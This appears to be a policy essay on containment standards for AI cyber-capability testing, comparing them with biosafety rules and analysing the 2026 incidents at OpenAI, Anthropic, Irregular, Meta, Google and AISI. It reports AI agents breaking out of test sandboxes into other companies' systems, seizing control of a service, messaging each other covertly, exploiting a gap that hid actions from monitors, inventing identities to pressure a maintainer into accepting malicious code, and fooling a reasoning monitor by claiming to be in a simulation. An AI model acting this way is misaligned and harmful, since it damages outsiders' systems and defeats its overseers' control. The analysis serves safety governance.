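In biosafety, the protection an experiment needs also depends on the staff, which undercuts the excuse small organisations might offer that they lack the specialists for strict containment. A draft of the fourth edition of WHO's laboratory manual warns against assuming that a microbe's risk group directly determines the biosafety level, because the actual risk also depends on the procedure and on the competence of the people doing it. An older edition of *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* tells assessors to consider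 the staff's training, skill and habits, and the condition of the equipment. An inexperienced team may therefore need more protection for the same experiment. If a start-up has no containment engineers, a biosafety officer would see that as a reason to add a safeguard or choose a simpler test.

American policy on the riskiest biology has also moved towards judging each experiment by what it could produce. Earlier rules were built around a limited list of pathogens (Cobb, *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, 2026). The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) instead lists seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen spread more easily or resist treatment. It bans federal funding for research that has a substantial risk of producing one of these outcomes with serious consequences for society, and sends borderline proposals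 to an independent review body. If a funded project unexpectedly falls into the banned category, the researcher must stop at once and notify the funding agency within 24 hours, whether they work at a small college or a large university.

Even these rules are harder for small institutions to meet. An institution that proposes federally funded work with the potential to become dangerous must set up a review committee of at least five qualified members with no conflicts of interest. The requirement is the same for every institution, but a small college may have to recruit members from outside, whereas a large medical school can probably find them among its own staff.

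Virologists themselves compared their field with AI in 2026. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that researchers had used the company's AI model, Claude, in work on modifying viruses, and several virologists objected. *Labs With Containment Breaches Shouldn't Throw Bioweapons*, by the virologist Angela Rasmussen (2026), retells the AI labs' breaches as a story in which viruses leak from one laboratory after another while an imagined member of the public asks for an investigation, then stricter regulation, then outside oversight. Rasmussen wrote that real virologists follow institutional, local, federal and sometimes international rules and "are not allowed to take catastrophic risks". In a post quoted in Honigsbaum's *Regulate or die!* (2026), she accused AI companies of a "reckless attitude toward security" and of talking about bioweapons to avoid scrutiny of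 their own products.

Rasmussen was defending her profession, so she had a reason to stress how well it behaves, but her story still illustrates the case for a single standard well. The member of the public in it wants to know whether the viruses can get out and who is checking, and never asks how much money a laboratory has.

### Why AI experiments are harder to grade

The rules for biologists are less uniform than the comparison suggests. CDC describes its manual as advisory, and the 2026 policy binds only researchers and institutions that receive or apply for federal money. The U.S. Government strongly encourages everyone else to adopt equivalent oversight, and it concedes that stopping all such research would take further legislation. Frontier labs are largely privately funded, so a similar policy for AI could fail to cover the companies whose models broke into other people's systems.

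Biologists also usually know which microbe they have in the dish. AI testers often run a test because they don't yet know what the model can do, so they have to choose the containment before they find out. Starting with strict containment and relaxing it as results come in would protect outsiders, but it would make the first test of any new model expensive, even if the model turns out to be harmless.

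A leaked AI agent would also spread differently from a pathogen, which IBTimes UK points out needs a host, a border and time, while an agent needs only an open connection. Containment for AI therefore relies more on stopping a run quickly. Enforcement also differs, because a supplier can refuse to send anthrax to an uncertified laboratory, but once a developer has published a model's weights, anyone can download them without being asked about their sandbox.

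Developers have a rough equivalent of biosafety levels. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), they mostly decide what risk is acceptable by setting capability thresholds, levels of performance that trigger particular protections. These thresholds depend on the model, so relying on them alone would repeat the mistake WHO warns about, leaving out the procedure and the staff. Many developers also measure marginal risk, the difference a model makes compared with some baseline, but they do not all use the same baseline. Two organisations could therefore grade the same experiment differently, even under a common standard.

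It also matters who assigns the grades. According to Honigsbaum, Kristian Andersen, a virologist at Scripps Research, objected that companies like Anthropic can decide for themselves whether a line of research is dangerous and then shut it down. Andersen was talking about biologists who use Claude, but the same worry applies to containment. If the largest labs assigned the grades, they could set them at a level only they could afford. A regulator or an independent body would be a safer choice, provided it consulted small groups as well as the labs.

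Any test that weighs costs against benefits is hard to apply to the most extreme risks. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases for AI, says that even a negligible chance of an existential catastrophe seems to make the severity of the risk infinite. It proposes ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") as a way to ease the problem, but it is hard to see how ALARP could do so by arithmetic alone. If the severity is infinite, no finite cost is grossly disproportionate, and every organisation would have to take every precaution that reduced the probability at all. The test works better for damage that can be measured in money, such as the cost of cleaning up after the break-ins of 2026. For catastrophes, a regulator would have to specify the precautions directly or forbid the experiment.

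### Whether danger follows size

If the largest labs always ran the most dangerous experiments, a rule for large labs would have nearly the same effect as a rule for dangerous experiments, so the choice between the two views would matter less.

Frontier labs get the most capable models first. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed models, but probably only by months rather than years. Once an open-weight model catches up to a given closed model, a university group can run tests that only a frontier lab could run before.

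A rule based on size would leave the university's duties unchanged when this happened. A rule based on danger would make the university contain the model as strictly as the lab should have done, unless the danger had since shrunk, for instance because software companies had fixed the flaws that the earlier model could exploit. HSE accepts looser controls when good evidence shows that a hazard is smaller than people thought, and insists on tighter ones when the evidence shows that it is larger.

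Small organisations do not always have to wait for an open-weight release to run a dangerous model. A third-party evaluator with a modest budget may be running one of the most dangerous models in existence before its release. Anthropic's three break-ins took place in an outside evaluator's environment. A regulator can learn little about the danger of a test from the size of the organisation running it if the model came from somewhere else.

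The number of runs is the strongest reason to expect more danger from large labs. If one run in 20,000 ends in a break-in, as the invented example assumes, a lab with 150,000 uncontained runs a year would cause an average of 7.5 break-ins annually. A group with 300 runs a year would cause one about every 67 years. A regulator with few inspectors should therefore inspect the lab first. But 500 such groups would together cause as many break-ins as the lab, so an exemption that is harmless for one group could be dangerous if it applied to all of them.

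Doing few runs also does little to limit the danger if each run is risky enough. The UK's AI Security Institute reported that agents went beyond their instructions and acted on the open internet in 10 of 122 cyber test runs, about one in 12. In the worst case, an agent invented online identities and used them to press the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code, which a human reviewer refused. This rate can't be compared with Anthropic's one in 47,000, because Anthropic counted break-ins, while the institute counted any such action in tests where it had deliberately allowed internet access. Still, at the institute's rate, a group that ran 300 tests under the same conditions would have agents exceed their instructions in this way in about 25 of them.

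In biosecurity, GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* similarly warns that AI may increase the number of "grey zone actors" who handle dangerous biological materials outside or at the margins of the usual protocols. Its examples are under-resourced laboratories, hobbyists and newcomers without biosafety capacity, most of whom mean no harm. This is a forecast about biology, not a count of accidents, but it is another reason not to assume that small organisations are safe.

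An organisation's size is therefore a fair guide to how much danger it creates in a year, but a poor guide to the danger of any one test. A regulator could reasonably use size to decide where to send inspectors. But using it to decide who needs a closed sandbox would exempt small evaluators that have unreleased models.

### The cost to independent research

A single standard could leave the most dangerous experiments to the few companies rich enough to contain them. Universities and non-profits check what those companies claim about their models. If they could no longer do this, the public would have to rely more on the companies' word. In Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026), infectious disease experts raise a similar objection to the new American policy, warning that limits on carefully regulated research could leave the country less prepared for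 future outbreaks.

HSE has a way of counting this kind of loss, although it designed the method for workplaces. A safety measure sometimes moves a risk instead of removing it, as when a ventilation system clears fumes from a workshop by blowing them at the neighbours. HSE subtracts the neighbours' extra risk from the benefit of the ventilation. Similarly, if costly containment ended outside testing, and a lab then released a dangerous model that outside testers would have caught, the harm should count against the containment requirement. This would justify a lower standard only if the outside tests prevented more harm than they risked and the testers could not afford to make them safer.

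Small research organisations would often still have a way to do their work under a single standard. Much independent research involves no dangerous tests, since people can study small models or examine a lab's records and safety documents without running a capable agent on a cyber task. Where a dangerous test is necessary, someone else can pay for the containment. A lab that wants outsiders to test its unreleased model can host them or cover their costs, and a government can fund a facility for several groups to share.

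More than 100 researchers proposed a similar approach to biological data in the journal *Science* in February 2026. They wanted governments to restrict access to a narrow band of new and sensitive pathogen data, leave most data open, and make sure the restrictions did not exclude "researchers from less wealthy institutions or nations", according to Newsmax's *Scientists* (2026). Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University, a co-author, said that legitimate researchers should have access, but that nobody should post such data where no one can track who downloads it. The same approach to AI would mean helping small groups meet the standard instead of lowering it for them.

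With a subsidy, the people who want the research done pay for its containment, whereas a lower standard puts other people's servers at risk without their owners' consent. Groups that check the labs' claims would be safer with public money, because a lab that funds its critics' containment can withdraw the funding.

If nobody helps the group pay for containment, a strict rule will prevent some research, and how much depends on the damage a test could do. When an activity's essential purpose leaves no safer design, HSE normally uses ALARP to reduce the risk rather than to forbid the activity. In the invented example, a factor of 10 would require the group with 300 runs to buy the $3 million system or give up the test once the average break-in did $20 million of damage. Under the Hand formula, that threshold would be $200 million.

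## The case against a heavier duty on the largest labs

Some objections to a heavier duty on the largest labs start from the worry that it could discourage testing. A large lab can afford the required containment but might still decide that testing was no longer worthwhile. A similar worry applies to small groups, which may have to give up a dangerous test if they cannot afford the containment.

### Whether labs would stop testing

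Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, draws on American agency law, the rules for people who act on someone else's behalf. It expects more care from an agent with special skills. By analogy, an AI agent built for a particular field, such as tax advice, would have to meet a higher standard than a general-purpose agent doing the same work. Kolt finds this reasonable at first glance, but warns that well-resourced developers such as OpenAI and Google might then avoid building specialised agents. Companies with less money would build them instead, and their agents might be less reliable and less safe.

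Kolt's higher standard depends on what the agent is for, so it would apply to a start-up as well as to OpenAI. But when several companies contribute to the same harm, he suggests dividing the liability partly by the technical and financial resources each had to prevent it or pay for it afterwards.

His reasoning about incentives does carry over to safety testing, and in one way it is stronger there. A lab loses sales if it decides not to build a tax agent, but it loses none by skipping a reduced-safeguard evaluation and may even release its model sooner. If the law attached a heavier duty to these tests but let labs decide whether to run them, the easiest way to comply would be to run fewer. Other people's servers would be safer during development, but the lab would know less about the model it was about to release.

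If a heavier duty covered only tests on a lab's own computers, a lab could also avoid it by outsourcing its tests. Irregular, an Israeli start-up, has tested models for OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, and it supplied the environment in which Anthropic's models broke into three companies. Its co-founder Omer Nevo put its staff at 50 in September, in Globes' *Irregular at center of tech giants' hacking storm*, which says that Irregular's environment saves the AI giants from needing hundreds of security personnel. The labs hired Irregular without any heavier duty in place, so they evidently have other reasons to outsource, and such a duty would give them another.

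Careful drafting could prevent both responses. A lab could not skip a test that the law required before release, and it would gain nothing by sending a model to a smaller firm if the duty followed the model. Labs also have to contain their models during training, and they cannot stop training models without giving up their business. Kolt's argument is therefore a good reason not to apply the duty only to voluntary tests, but a much weaker reason to reject the duty altogether.

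### Uncertainty about what the law demands

Under a negligence rule, a developer that took reasonable care is not liable if its model breaks into another company's systems, whereas under strict liability it would have to pay for the harm however careful it had been. The two rules differ less when nobody can say in advance what reasonable care involves. After a break-in, investigators can usually find some precaution that would have prevented it, and in hindsight it tends to look easy.

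Suppose a lab has done its best and still faces $500 of expected harm per run. If courts would find it negligent after 80 percent of the remaining break-ins, it would expect to pay $400 per run, compared with $500 under strict liability, so its care would give it very little protection. A higher standard for the largest labs could make rulings even harder to predict, because courts would also have to decide how much higher the standard should be.

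This objection has little force for basic precautions. The scientists' open letter in favour of disconnection calls some of the incidents "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices", according to *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*. A lab can find out what standard practice is before anyone sues it. But standard practice may not be enough. In Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), Matt Fredrikson, who runs the testing firm Gray Swan, said that a tester could follow every best practice and still probably need new ones. A lab can fairly ask what the new precautions are before a court penalises it for leaving them out.

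Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that the government authorise private bodies to certify developers that meet a heightened standard of care. Joining would be voluntary, and certified developers would be protected from tort claims (private lawsuits over harm) when customers misused their models. Several certifiers would compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking, with safeguards to stop them from competing by being lax.

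Ball, like Kolt, is willing to ask more of the leading developers. He wants policy to concentrate on frontier firms because new and dangerous capabilities will probably appear there first, a government can keep track of a few firms without hiring many more officials, and the rest of the industry is likely to copy their practices. He would also regulate the whole firm, including its research and internal use of models. His proposal would, in effect, reward the largest labs for accepting a higher standard.

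But protection against claims over customer misuse would not have applied to the failures of 2026, because no customer misused a model in the Hugging Face break-in or in Irregular's tests. A certifier might have inspected the sandboxes and found the weaknesses, but certification would not protect a lab from being sued over its own failed containment. A voluntary scheme also misses any lab that thinks the protection isn't worth the trouble, which may include the careless ones.

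### Whether sealed tests measure enough

Some security specialists object to one of the precautions, keeping sandboxes off the internet. Researchers have done this for a generation so that the malicious software they study cannot hurt anyone. Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) reports that in August 2026, after the break-ins, AI labs and security firms debated whether to connect some sandboxes deliberately. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, argued that measuring a model's abilities means getting as close as possible to the threat in question.

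Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* argues that real attackers use the internet, so a test without it is less realistic and may fail to serve its purpose of reducing the risk of misuse after release. If a model does badly in a sealed test because it could not look something up, its developer may underestimate the risk and release it with safeguards that are too weak.

TNW's *AI firms debate connecting test sandboxes to the internet after breaches* (2026) observes that Irregular is "not a disinterested party", since its own misconfigurations had let models reach the internet. But the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which has no testing business to protect, had worked on the same principle. In a statement quoted by CyberScoop, AISI said that deliberately allowing internet access was "standard in our cyber testing" before its own incident.

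Federico Charosky, founder of the security firm Quorum Cyber, offered a weaker argument for testing models on the internet. He told Insurance Journal that this was already happening, intentionally or not, and that "the damage is done". A company that could be harmed next has no reason to accept that. Gabriel Bernadett-Shapiro, a research scientist at the security company SentinelOne, said there might be victims nobody knows about. If he is right, testers should learn to monitor what their models are doing before they connect more of them.

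On the other side, Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy told Semafor that keeping models off the internet during a test is a matter of "basic control measures". Irregular cut off internet access for all the models it tests and did not plan to restore it until it had a new way to contain them, according to a person familiar with the matter. Some experts were not surprised that models told to look for weaknesses had used an open connection, but said that monitoring could have revealed this in time to stop the experiment, according to Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines*.

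By the autumn, the two sides had similar positions. OpenAI had decided that models did not need the live internet for training or for "most evaluation", as Engadget quotes it, which leaves room for exceptions. AISI had paused its highest-risk cyber tests after its incident. According to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI then tightened its controls on internet access, began monitoring tests in real time and reconsidered their design. It was ready to resume most of its testing around the start of October, about two months after the incident. Even the scientists who signed the open letter treat disconnection as a starting point, and they want an international body to standardise methods that would safely allow more access, as dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* reports.

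The remaining disagreement is about a minority of tests. A stored copy of the web works well when a model needs to read a manual. It works less well for testing how a model deals with live services or people, although testers could build imitation services and recruit volunteers. If a tester needs the real internet, the test loses its isolation layer, and the tester has to compensate with monitoring and the power to stop a run. Where the realism argument succeeds, it therefore adds to the tester's duties. It applies equally to frontier labs and small evaluators, so it doesn't justify a lighter standard for the labs. OpenAI said in August that it would review how it assesses requests for internet access in outside tests, a process that at least requires someone to request access.

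### Whether penalties discourage honesty

A lab that searches its records for break-ins and publishes what it finds gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue it, and it can avoid this by not searching. If Anthropic had not searched its old test runs, two of the companies its models broke into might never have found out. Heavier penalties for the largest labs would make such searches riskier for them.

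A small calculation shows when this would happen. Suppose a lab that cares only about money discovers a break-in that nobody else has noticed. It will pay a penalty D if it reports the break-in. If it keeps quiet, someone exposes it with probability q, and it then pays a larger penalty S. Reporting is cheaper only if

D < q × S.

If the penalty for a disclosed containment failure is $10 million and a concealed failure has a one in five chance of exposure, the penalty for concealment must exceed $50 million to make disclosure cheaper. Tripling both penalties for the largest labs would not change which choice is cheaper. Tripling only the penalty for disclosed failures would make concealment cheaper unless the penalty for concealment exceeded $150 million. A regulator can therefore punish large labs more heavily without discouraging disclosure, as long as the penalty for concealment rises in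 proportion.

The calculation assumes that the lab knows about the break-in. To stop labs from choosing not to know, a regulator would have to require them to keep and search records of their tests. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* recommends something similar for testing contracts, so that an evaluator who discovers a faulty setup months later can tell each customer whether its runs were affected.

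The events of 2026 are mixed evidence for the fear that companies are punished for honesty. California sued OpenAI after the company admitted that its agents were responsible for the Hugging Face breach. But Hugging Face had already made the intrusion public, so silence might not have protected OpenAI for long. Nevo told Globes that Irregular had lost no clients over the incidents and that its relationships with them had grown stronger, though he has an obvious interest in saying so.

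Vague disclosure drew more criticism than full disclosure. Irregular did not say how many incidents there had been. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over 'spin' in AI hacking postmortem*, Alan Woodward, a computer science professor at the University of Surrey, complained that an outsider could not check anything in Irregular's account. The same article contrasts Irregular's post with AISI's report, which named the models, gave the times when staff detected the activity and promised an independent review. AISI counted 19 unauthorised actions and said it had contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. But AISI is a public body without shareholders or customers, so it probably has less to lose from candour than a company does.

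Compulsory reporting would remove much of the advantage of staying silent. The open letter asks for it, along with eventual publication. The European Union's AI Act already requires providers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay, but TNW noted in August that no European authority had publicly said it had been notified of these break-ins. They may not count as serious incidents under the Act, and an enforcement unit of roughly 36 people would struggle to discover unreported incidents.

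### Two complaints about competition

Containment can slow a lab down. OpenAI acknowledges that its stricter requirements since July "slow the pace of model releases", though it thinks the extra confidence is worth it. Engadget reports that it paused frontier training in September and restarted on October 1. A pause of a few weeks matters to a company whose closest rivals are only months behind, but much of the work that follows, such as building a closed network, does not need repeating for each model.

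NDTV's *Experts Urge "Immediate Changes" To Prevent Rogue AI* reports that the Trump administration opposes binding regulation that could hinder innovation amid fierce competition with China, and has promoted a voluntary code instead. The argument from foreign competition applies to any binding rule that slows American developers, however many companies it covers. Applying the rule to everyone who runs the same dangerous tests would stop a less careful domestic rival from gaining an advantage. Stopping foreign rivals from gaining one would require an agreement between governments, and the international body that the scientists propose would help only if China took part.

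The opposite complaint is that heavy duties protect the largest labs, because smaller competitors cannot afford to comply. For a start-up with $50 million in revenue, the $3 million containment system from the earlier example would cost 6 percent of revenue, a share hundreds of times larger than OpenAI's. Ball raises a related problem with rules that apply to any model above a fixed technical threshold. He expected the cost of a given AI capability to fall about tenfold within roughly a year, so a threshold that covers only the leaders today would later cover smaller firms that might be unable to comply. This is one of his reasons for regulating firms instead of models.

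It is hard to see how a duty on the largest labs alone could both hold them back and shut out their smaller domestic rivals, since those rivals would be exempt. The worry about entrenchment is an objection to making every developer meet the same expensive standard, and it counts in favour of asking more of the largest labs. Both complaints could be true of a rule that covered every American developer, since it might help the largest ones against American start-ups while slowing them all against Chinese competitors.

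### What the objections leave standing

The security expert Bruce Schneier makes the most sweeping objection to containment. In *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, he writes that "attempts at control are futile", and he wants policy to turn to defence. Better defences would help the companies that models might attack. But even if nobody can stop dangerous capabilities from spreading, a lab can still disconnect a particular test from the internet, which protects companies that have not yet improved their defences. The realism argument applies only to full disconnection, and only for some tests. The argument from competition applies to any containment expensive enough to slow a lab down, but has little force against a cheap precaution.

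The other arguments are about enforcement. Someone could accept Kolt's points about incentives, distrust the courts and want leniency for labs that own up, yet still believe that every lab should have all five layers of containment. AISI takes roughly this position. It wants developers to adopt better technical practices urgently, but its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says it is "not seeking to mandate requirements". The open letter calls for much the same improvements but argues that voluntary commitments will not be enough to achieve them.

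## Whether lack of resources caused the failures of 2026

The known containment failures of 2026 involve OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, along with a start-up that all four had hired and a British government institute. Much of the argument about wealthy labs assumes that money improves containment. If that were right, the failures should have happened mostly at organisations that were short of money. But a rich company can still leave a department short of staff, so the details of each incident matter.

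A lack of money caused a failure if the organisation wanted a precaution and couldn't pay for it. The cause was something else if nobody thought of the precaution, if the people who saw a danger didn't tell the people in charge, or if someone considered stopping a test and decided to carry on. These causes overlap, because an organisation with more money can hire people to pay attention. One way to separate them is to imagine that the organisation had another $3 million, the price of the containment system in the invented example, and the same managers with the same beliefs and priorities. If they would probably have spent the money on something else, a lack of money did not cause the failure.

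### What OpenAI's staff knew before the breach

OpenAI had several chances to prevent the Hugging Face breach or to notice it sooner. By May 26, agents in training runs had reached the internet without permission and were leaving messages for one another, according to OpenAI's August technical report. An internal team noticed both at about that time.

On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, after which on-call staff let a cyber test continue. Responders saw that agents were exchanging messages through a shared software service, but they did not see that the agents had taken administrator-level control of it the day before. OpenAI discovered this only on July 5, after the agents' activity crashed the service. Staff took the service offline, added protections over two days and restarted cyber tests on July 7.

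The next day, agents got onto the internet again. They broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and July 13, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. OpenAI contacted the company on July 17, but only as a customer worried about its own data. A new alert on July 19 led to another investigation, and on July 20 OpenAI realised that its own agents were probably responsible.

OpenAI would have needed few resources to make better use of these chances. In May, someone needed to tell the people in charge of incident response what the team had seen. In June, someone needed to end a run, and in July, someone needed to keep the tests off until OpenAI understood what its agents had been doing. Delay is expensive for a company racing to release models, but by July 25 OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the model behind most of the activity, so it had the means to pause one test in June.

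OpenAI points out that some of this is easier to see in hindsight. Models in a cyber test are supposed to attack things, so activity that would alarm a bank's security team can look like an ordinary run. That makes the decision of June 27 understandable. The restart on July 7 is harder to excuse, because by then responders knew that agents had taken over a service meant only for fetching software and had controlled it for more than a week.

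OpenAI's size may have made the failures worse. On July 6 the leaders in charge of incident response still did not know that agents were exchanging messages, although an internal team had seen this in May and responders saw it again in June. In a research group of ten people, whoever noticed the messages would probably have known who was deciding about the restart. But a group that small might not have had the monitoring tool that raised the alerts in June and on July 19. At OpenAI, the people who received those alerts did not act on them in time.

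Outside researchers quickly found more gaps once OpenAI let them look. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher for a pilot review that ran from July 21 to August 11. They found a weakness that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, according to Soni and Mehraj in *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI says it has since patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, although neither group has verified this. Two researchers for three weeks is a small expense, but OpenAI had to give up some secrecy because they needed its internal code and documents.

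OpenAI's extra effort after July did not end the problems immediately either. *Rogue Agents Investigation* (Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues, 2026) examined reports that OpenAI's agents had targeted the Australian government and other organisations between March and September.

### Unknown flaws in the software

OpenAI's best defence remains that its supplier's software had unknown flaws, and even a rich company cannot install a fix that doesn't exist. OpenAI found one such flaw in early July, blocked it and reported it to the supplier on July 6, but the agents that reached the internet two days later used a different one.

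More money might have helped here. OpenAI has since used its own models to search critical parts of its infrastructure for weaknesses, and it could have paid for such a search earlier. But no search finds every flaw, so a better-funded OpenAI could still have lost its isolation layer on July 8.

The unknown flaws do not explain the restart, though. By July 7 OpenAI knew that its agents could find and use a flaw that the software's developer had missed, so it should have expected them to try to get past other barriers, even those with no known flaws.

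The labs knew about the general danger too. In May 2026 METR published a report on 44 incidents in which AI agents had deliberately acted against their users' intentions, in some cases by escaping from a sandbox. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had contributed information to the report, according to the news site The Decoder.

OpenAI also blames impossible tasks. On May 8, for example, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files that it could not reach, and it kept looking for a way to get them. OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible. Checking that a task can be done takes staff time rather than expensive equipment. One careful researcher could check a handful of tests, but a lab with many thousands of tasks needs more people or good software, so a small organisation might find this precaution easier than a large one would.

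### Anthropic's open connection

Anthropic's test environment had an internet connection that was accidentally left open, so its models did not need an unknown flaw to get online. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company and its outside evaluator, Irregular, had misunderstood each other. Anthropic told its models that they had no internet access, and neither company knew this was false.

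Anthropic lists several steps that could have exposed the mistake, including a careful check of every connection before the tests, live monitoring, and a more thorough review of the records afterwards. Checking the connections is about the cheapest precaution in containment. Live monitoring costs more, but it would have had plenty of time to expose the mistake, because each run lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours.

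Anthropic began its review on July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and by the next day had identified three incidents that had gone unnoticed for months. The earliest dated from April.

In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth incident, which had occurred in January and gone unnoticed for about seven months. The July search had missed the relevant records, and staff came across them in August while gathering material for METR.

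Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million records of model activity. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged, and the search found no other case as serious. Only a rich lab could have run a search this large. But a search that took about a day had already found three of the four incidents, and the wider one provided reassurance but found no fifth incident. Anthropic could have run the shorter search in April if anyone had thought to.

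In a letter of August 10, US Representative Greg Casar (2026) asked Anthropic whether anyone there or at Irregular had observed anything unusual before July 23, and who, if anyone, had been responsible for reviewing the network logs. If nobody had that job, the companies had organised the work badly. If someone had it but faced more logs than they could read, a shortage of staff would better explain what went wrong.

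Anthropic replied on August 24. In a second letter, on September 2, Casar called the reply "insufficient" and wrote that it had not addressed this question. He also complained that Anthropic had withheld the logs and had not fully answered whether the three incidents were the only ones. The company disclosed the fourth incident a week later.

Casar argued that nothing in the reply suggested Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The dates support him, since Anthropic found nothing until another company's failure prompted it to look.

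### The engineers who worked on something else

In early April, before it knew about any of these incidents, Anthropic began a company-wide drive to strengthen its defences. It moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Researchers also rotated into safeguards and security, and product teams paused most new features. Teams had to meet strict criteria before returning to their old work, and most had done so by early summer. Yet Anthropic says this work "missed" evaluations, especially those run by outsiders.

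Anthropic moved all these people, yet the connection in Irregular's environment stayed open, which is the best evidence that a lack of resources was not the cause. As part of the drive, Anthropic set its own computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default. It knew the right precaution and had the resources to take it, but did not make sure its evaluator had taken it too.

The drive came too late to prevent the January incident, and perhaps the one in April. But according to Casar's letter, another incident happened in June, when the drive had been running for about two months.

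A likely reason for the oversight is that Anthropic was mainly protecting itself. It worried about attackers stealing a model and about its own agents getting into systems where they did not belong. The cyber tests ran on separate machines with no access to Anthropic's sensitive systems or customer data, so a failure there would have seemed harmless to Anthropic. It now says it needs to rethink such risks, because a capable agent can be dangerous even in an environment that contains nothing valuable.

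Anthropic was short of staff in one respect. By the spring it was producing training environments faster than its systems could vet them, and a person had to judge each one that the software flagged. Wealth can cause this kind of shortage, because a lab with more computing power can run more experiments, and every experiment needs checking. A lab may therefore have too few checkers even if it employs more of them than any other lab.

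A lab can deal with such a shortage by running fewer experiments until the checkers catch up, and Anthropic did something similar. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month. During the freeze it flagged more than 10 percent of the environments for problems such as broken tasks and wrong settings, and returned those to use only after repairs. Even so, human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. More staff would not necessarily have prevented that, and a second monitoring tool might not have changed the minds of OpenAI's on-call staff in June.

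More spending on the wrong kind of monitoring might also have achieved little. Before July, Anthropic usually ran automated reviews on a sample of its evaluation records after the tests had finished. It later tested newer monitors on the incident records. Monitors that block a model's actions live caught the behaviour reliably, but those that examine a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the most serious incident, because the model kept claiming to be in a simulation and the monitor accepted the claim. Anthropic learned this only from the incident, so even with a larger budget in the spring it would not have known which monitor to choose.

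### One supplier and four labs

Irregular, which had a staff of about 50, comes closest to having lacked resources. It says that a typical job involves at least thousands of simulations and usually has to be completed in 48 to 72 hours. A team that size could easily skip a check under such a deadline. But Irregular had raised about $80 million, according to the Israeli news site CTech, so a $3 million containment system would have cost less than 4 percent of that.

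Irregular attributes part of the trouble to "human oversight". Its engineers gave one scenario a fictional company name that happened to match a real website. Their usual background check missed the site, which was little known. A bigger team might have been more thorough, but the name would have done no harm if the environment had been closed.

Irregular says that the problem came from a single scenario, but Anthropic describes a different scenario for each of its first three incidents. Irregular's fictional target shared a name with a real company in only one of the three. If Anthropic is right, a better check on names would have prevented only that incident, while a check on the connection would have prevented all three.

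Irregular makes a stronger case about monitoring. In a cyber test, nearly everything a model does looks like an attack, so ordinary security software constantly raises alerts. Incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Irregular says the field needs better tools to detect these incidents. A firm with 50 employees is less able to pay for their development than a frontier lab.

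The labs could have developed such safeguards for everyone, however. Within about a month of its disclosure, Anthropic had built software that blocks a model when it tries to leave a test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access. Anthropic had the money and engineers to build it in the spring, but decided to do so only after the incidents. Irregular believes that better use of existing safeguards could prevent most such incidents, although it warns that this may stop being true as models improve.

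Irregular's mistake also affected three other labs. OpenAI said on August 4 that a misconfiguration had let its models reach the public internet during a test that should have been isolated. Meta gave a similar account of one of its models, which had exploited a weakness in another company's service. Infosecurity Magazine's *Meta Joins OpenAI and Anthropic in Reporting AI Exploit Incident* reports that Meta learned of the incident from Irregular. Alex Goller of the security company Illumio told the magazine that the coincidence was either a stunt or a sign that the labs "weren't paying enough attention during testing". Nothing in the companies' accounts suggests a stunt.

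Google was the last of the four labs to disclose. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Irregular had told all four in late July. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reported that on August 7 Irregular was still declining to say whether any clients other than Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had experienced the problem. The public therefore waited weeks for information that Irregular and Google already had and could have released with almost no resources.

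These four clients' wealth did not prevent the failures. Google and Meta have far more money than Irregular, and either could have sent an engineer to check the connection. Each lab may have assumed that a specialist firm had already done so. Hiring an expert supplier is usually a sensible way to spend money on safety, but it can leave each side believing the other has taken care of a task. Anthropic and Irregular had this kind of misunderstanding about internet access.

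### The AI Security Institute's deliberate choice

AISI left its internet connection open on purpose to make the tests more realistic. It did 122 test runs on seven models between July 25 and July 28 to compare an existing practice network with a new one, according to Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test*. Of the 19 unauthorised actions, 17 came from Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI called the test conditions "deliberately permissive", as quoted in Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026).

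AISI wanted the connection open, so another $3 million would not have closed it. The money could have paid for live monitoring, which AISI introduced after the incident. AISI could also have delayed the runs, which it started four days after OpenAI announced that its agents were responsible for the Hugging Face attack and two days after Anthropic stopped all its own cyber tests. AISI may not have known about Anthropic's pause, since Anthropic said nothing publicly until July 30, but it had OpenAI's announcement, which was reason enough to have someone monitor the runs.

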